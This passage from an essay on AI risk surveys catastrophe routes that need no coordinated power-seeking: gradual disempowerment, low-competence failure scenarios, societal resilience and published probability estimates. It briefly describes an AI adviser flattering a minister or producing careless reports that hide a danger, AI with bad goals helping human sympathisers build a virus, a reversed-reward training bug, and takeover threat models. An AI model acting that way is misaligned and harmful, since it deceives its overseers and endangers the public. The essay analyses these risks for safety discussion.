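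Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this idea furthest and describe how people could lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking". They first observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers' pay has stayed around 60% of national income for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of people benefit from growing, shipping and serving it, and because the customer also earns money by doing useful work.

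If AI did most of the work, these ties would weaken. A state that gets most of its revenue from workers has a practical reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, but one funded mostly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to them. Strikes would have little effect. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to competitors that didn't. People might ask their government to protect them, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of their profits to change the law and public opinion.

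Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more severe one, they can't afford land, energy or even food, because AI systems put the same resources to more profitable use. Making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent either outcome, since the designers would face the same competition as everybody else.

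Critics on LessWrong reply that people would still own the companies and could redirect their AI whenever they saw the danger, and that politicians could still change the law. On this view, AI is more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone. That may be right, but owners who see a danger can't always act on it. Several heads of AI companies have said for years that the technology could be catastrophic, but have kept building it, partly because their competitors would build it anyway.

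The critics' reply also assumes that AI will give people honest warnings. Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser whether a popular new policy is making elections less meaningful. An honest adviser might say yes. A sycophantic one might offer several plausible reasons to think otherwise, and a careless one might produce a long report that never properly examines the question. Flattery and slop would weaken one of the main safeguards against gradual disempowerment, even if they could not cause it on their own.

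*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes less orderly ways that things could go wrong. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, but the systems in the paper are only slightly better than people in the fields that matter, and a competent society would catch and contain them. The danger comes from an incompetent society, in which a government orders a company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting exports, or a company rejects a safety technique because it would add 2% to costs.

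Silly mistakes do happen in practice. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a programming bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished.

These scenarios are only partly about AI that doesn't seek power. In some, the AI has plainly bad goals and works with human sympathisers to develop a dangerous virus while those in charge ignore the warnings. The scenarios illustrate that N and P both depend on how well people respond, so an AI can be dangerous without being brilliant or well hidden.

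One commenter doubted that such disasters could kill everyone without a far more capable AI. Many of these disasters would also interrupt AI development. For example, if malicious programs and worthless papers made the internet almost unusable, companies might struggle to design chips or train new models, and the problem would stop growing. This is a good argument against extinction, but a much weaker one against mass deaths, because a disaster big enough to shut down the world's chip factories could kill millions of people.

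### The case for resilience

A society that could withstand serious failures would be safer whichever kind of drift turned out to be common. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment is only one of the defences people need, and that resilience is the most neglected and must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely on every model behaving well or on keeping them away from people who would misuse them.

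Kapoor and colleagues hold this view because they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effect on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI might find promising drugs very fast, for example, but trials in patients would still take years. They criticise people who think such delays settle the argument, and want institutions to reform so that they can use AI well. They also see institutions as an important source of stability while this happens.

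Resilience can lower both P and N. A hospital that can manage without its computers for a week will cope better with a confused agent, a deliberate attack or an ordinary power cut, and it doesn't need to know which one it is facing. Resilience would also reduce the harm if people became too relaxed and more accidents happened, since people could recover from each one.

It offers less protection in the safety-research route, because once a company has deployed a far more capable system that seeks power, that system could attack the backups as well. Gradual disempowerment is hard to guard against because it weakens the institutions that would have to respond. There might also be too little time to prepare if AI came to improve itself very quickly, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt but want to test.

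In *What failure looks like*, Christiano found it hard to imagine people surviving a chain of failures unless they had first made a large effort to depend less on fragile machines, an effort that might itself be very expensive. He also warned that if people stop every small problem early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not take the danger seriously until a very large one happens.

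### Published estimates

Few published forecasts separate these routes. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various explanations were. Seventy-five of them replied.

| Explanation | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile superintelligence takes over | 10% to 12.5% |
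| Several AIs that seek influence (second half of *What failure looks like*) | 10% to 12.5% |
| AI that pursues easy measures (first half of *What failure looks like*) | 10% to 12.5% |
| A war that AI made worse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

The typical respondent thus gave the scenario that needs no power-seeking about as much weight as either of the two that do. (The medians don't add up to 100% because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person.) But respondents disagreed widely. At least one gave 70% or more to each scenario, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is also more than six years old, and respondents were not sure how to count some cases.

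According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, in 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. That total consists of a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and a 15% chance that the future is ruined in some other way. The last two add up to 24%, so more than half of the danger he saw involved no AI takeover. But much of that 24% came from what people might do to one another, so it is not an estimate of the harm from flattery, accidents and slop.

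No one appears to have published estimates of P, N or k, or of how likely each of those three kinds of failure is to cause a catastrophe. *We made a map of the doom debate*, from a 2026 project led by Sean Herrington, divides the possible disasters into a tree and lets readers enter their own probability for each branch and see how much their total changes. According to the second post in the series, each branch has one number for how likely a scenario is and another for how likely it is to end in disaster, as in the formula above.

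The tree also treats branches at the same level as mutually exclusive, which keeps the sums simple but makes some cases hard to classify. If careless research led a company to deploy an AI that then took over, readers could count the disaster as a failure of safety research or as a takeover. Someone who counted it only as a takeover would greatly underestimate the risk from slop.
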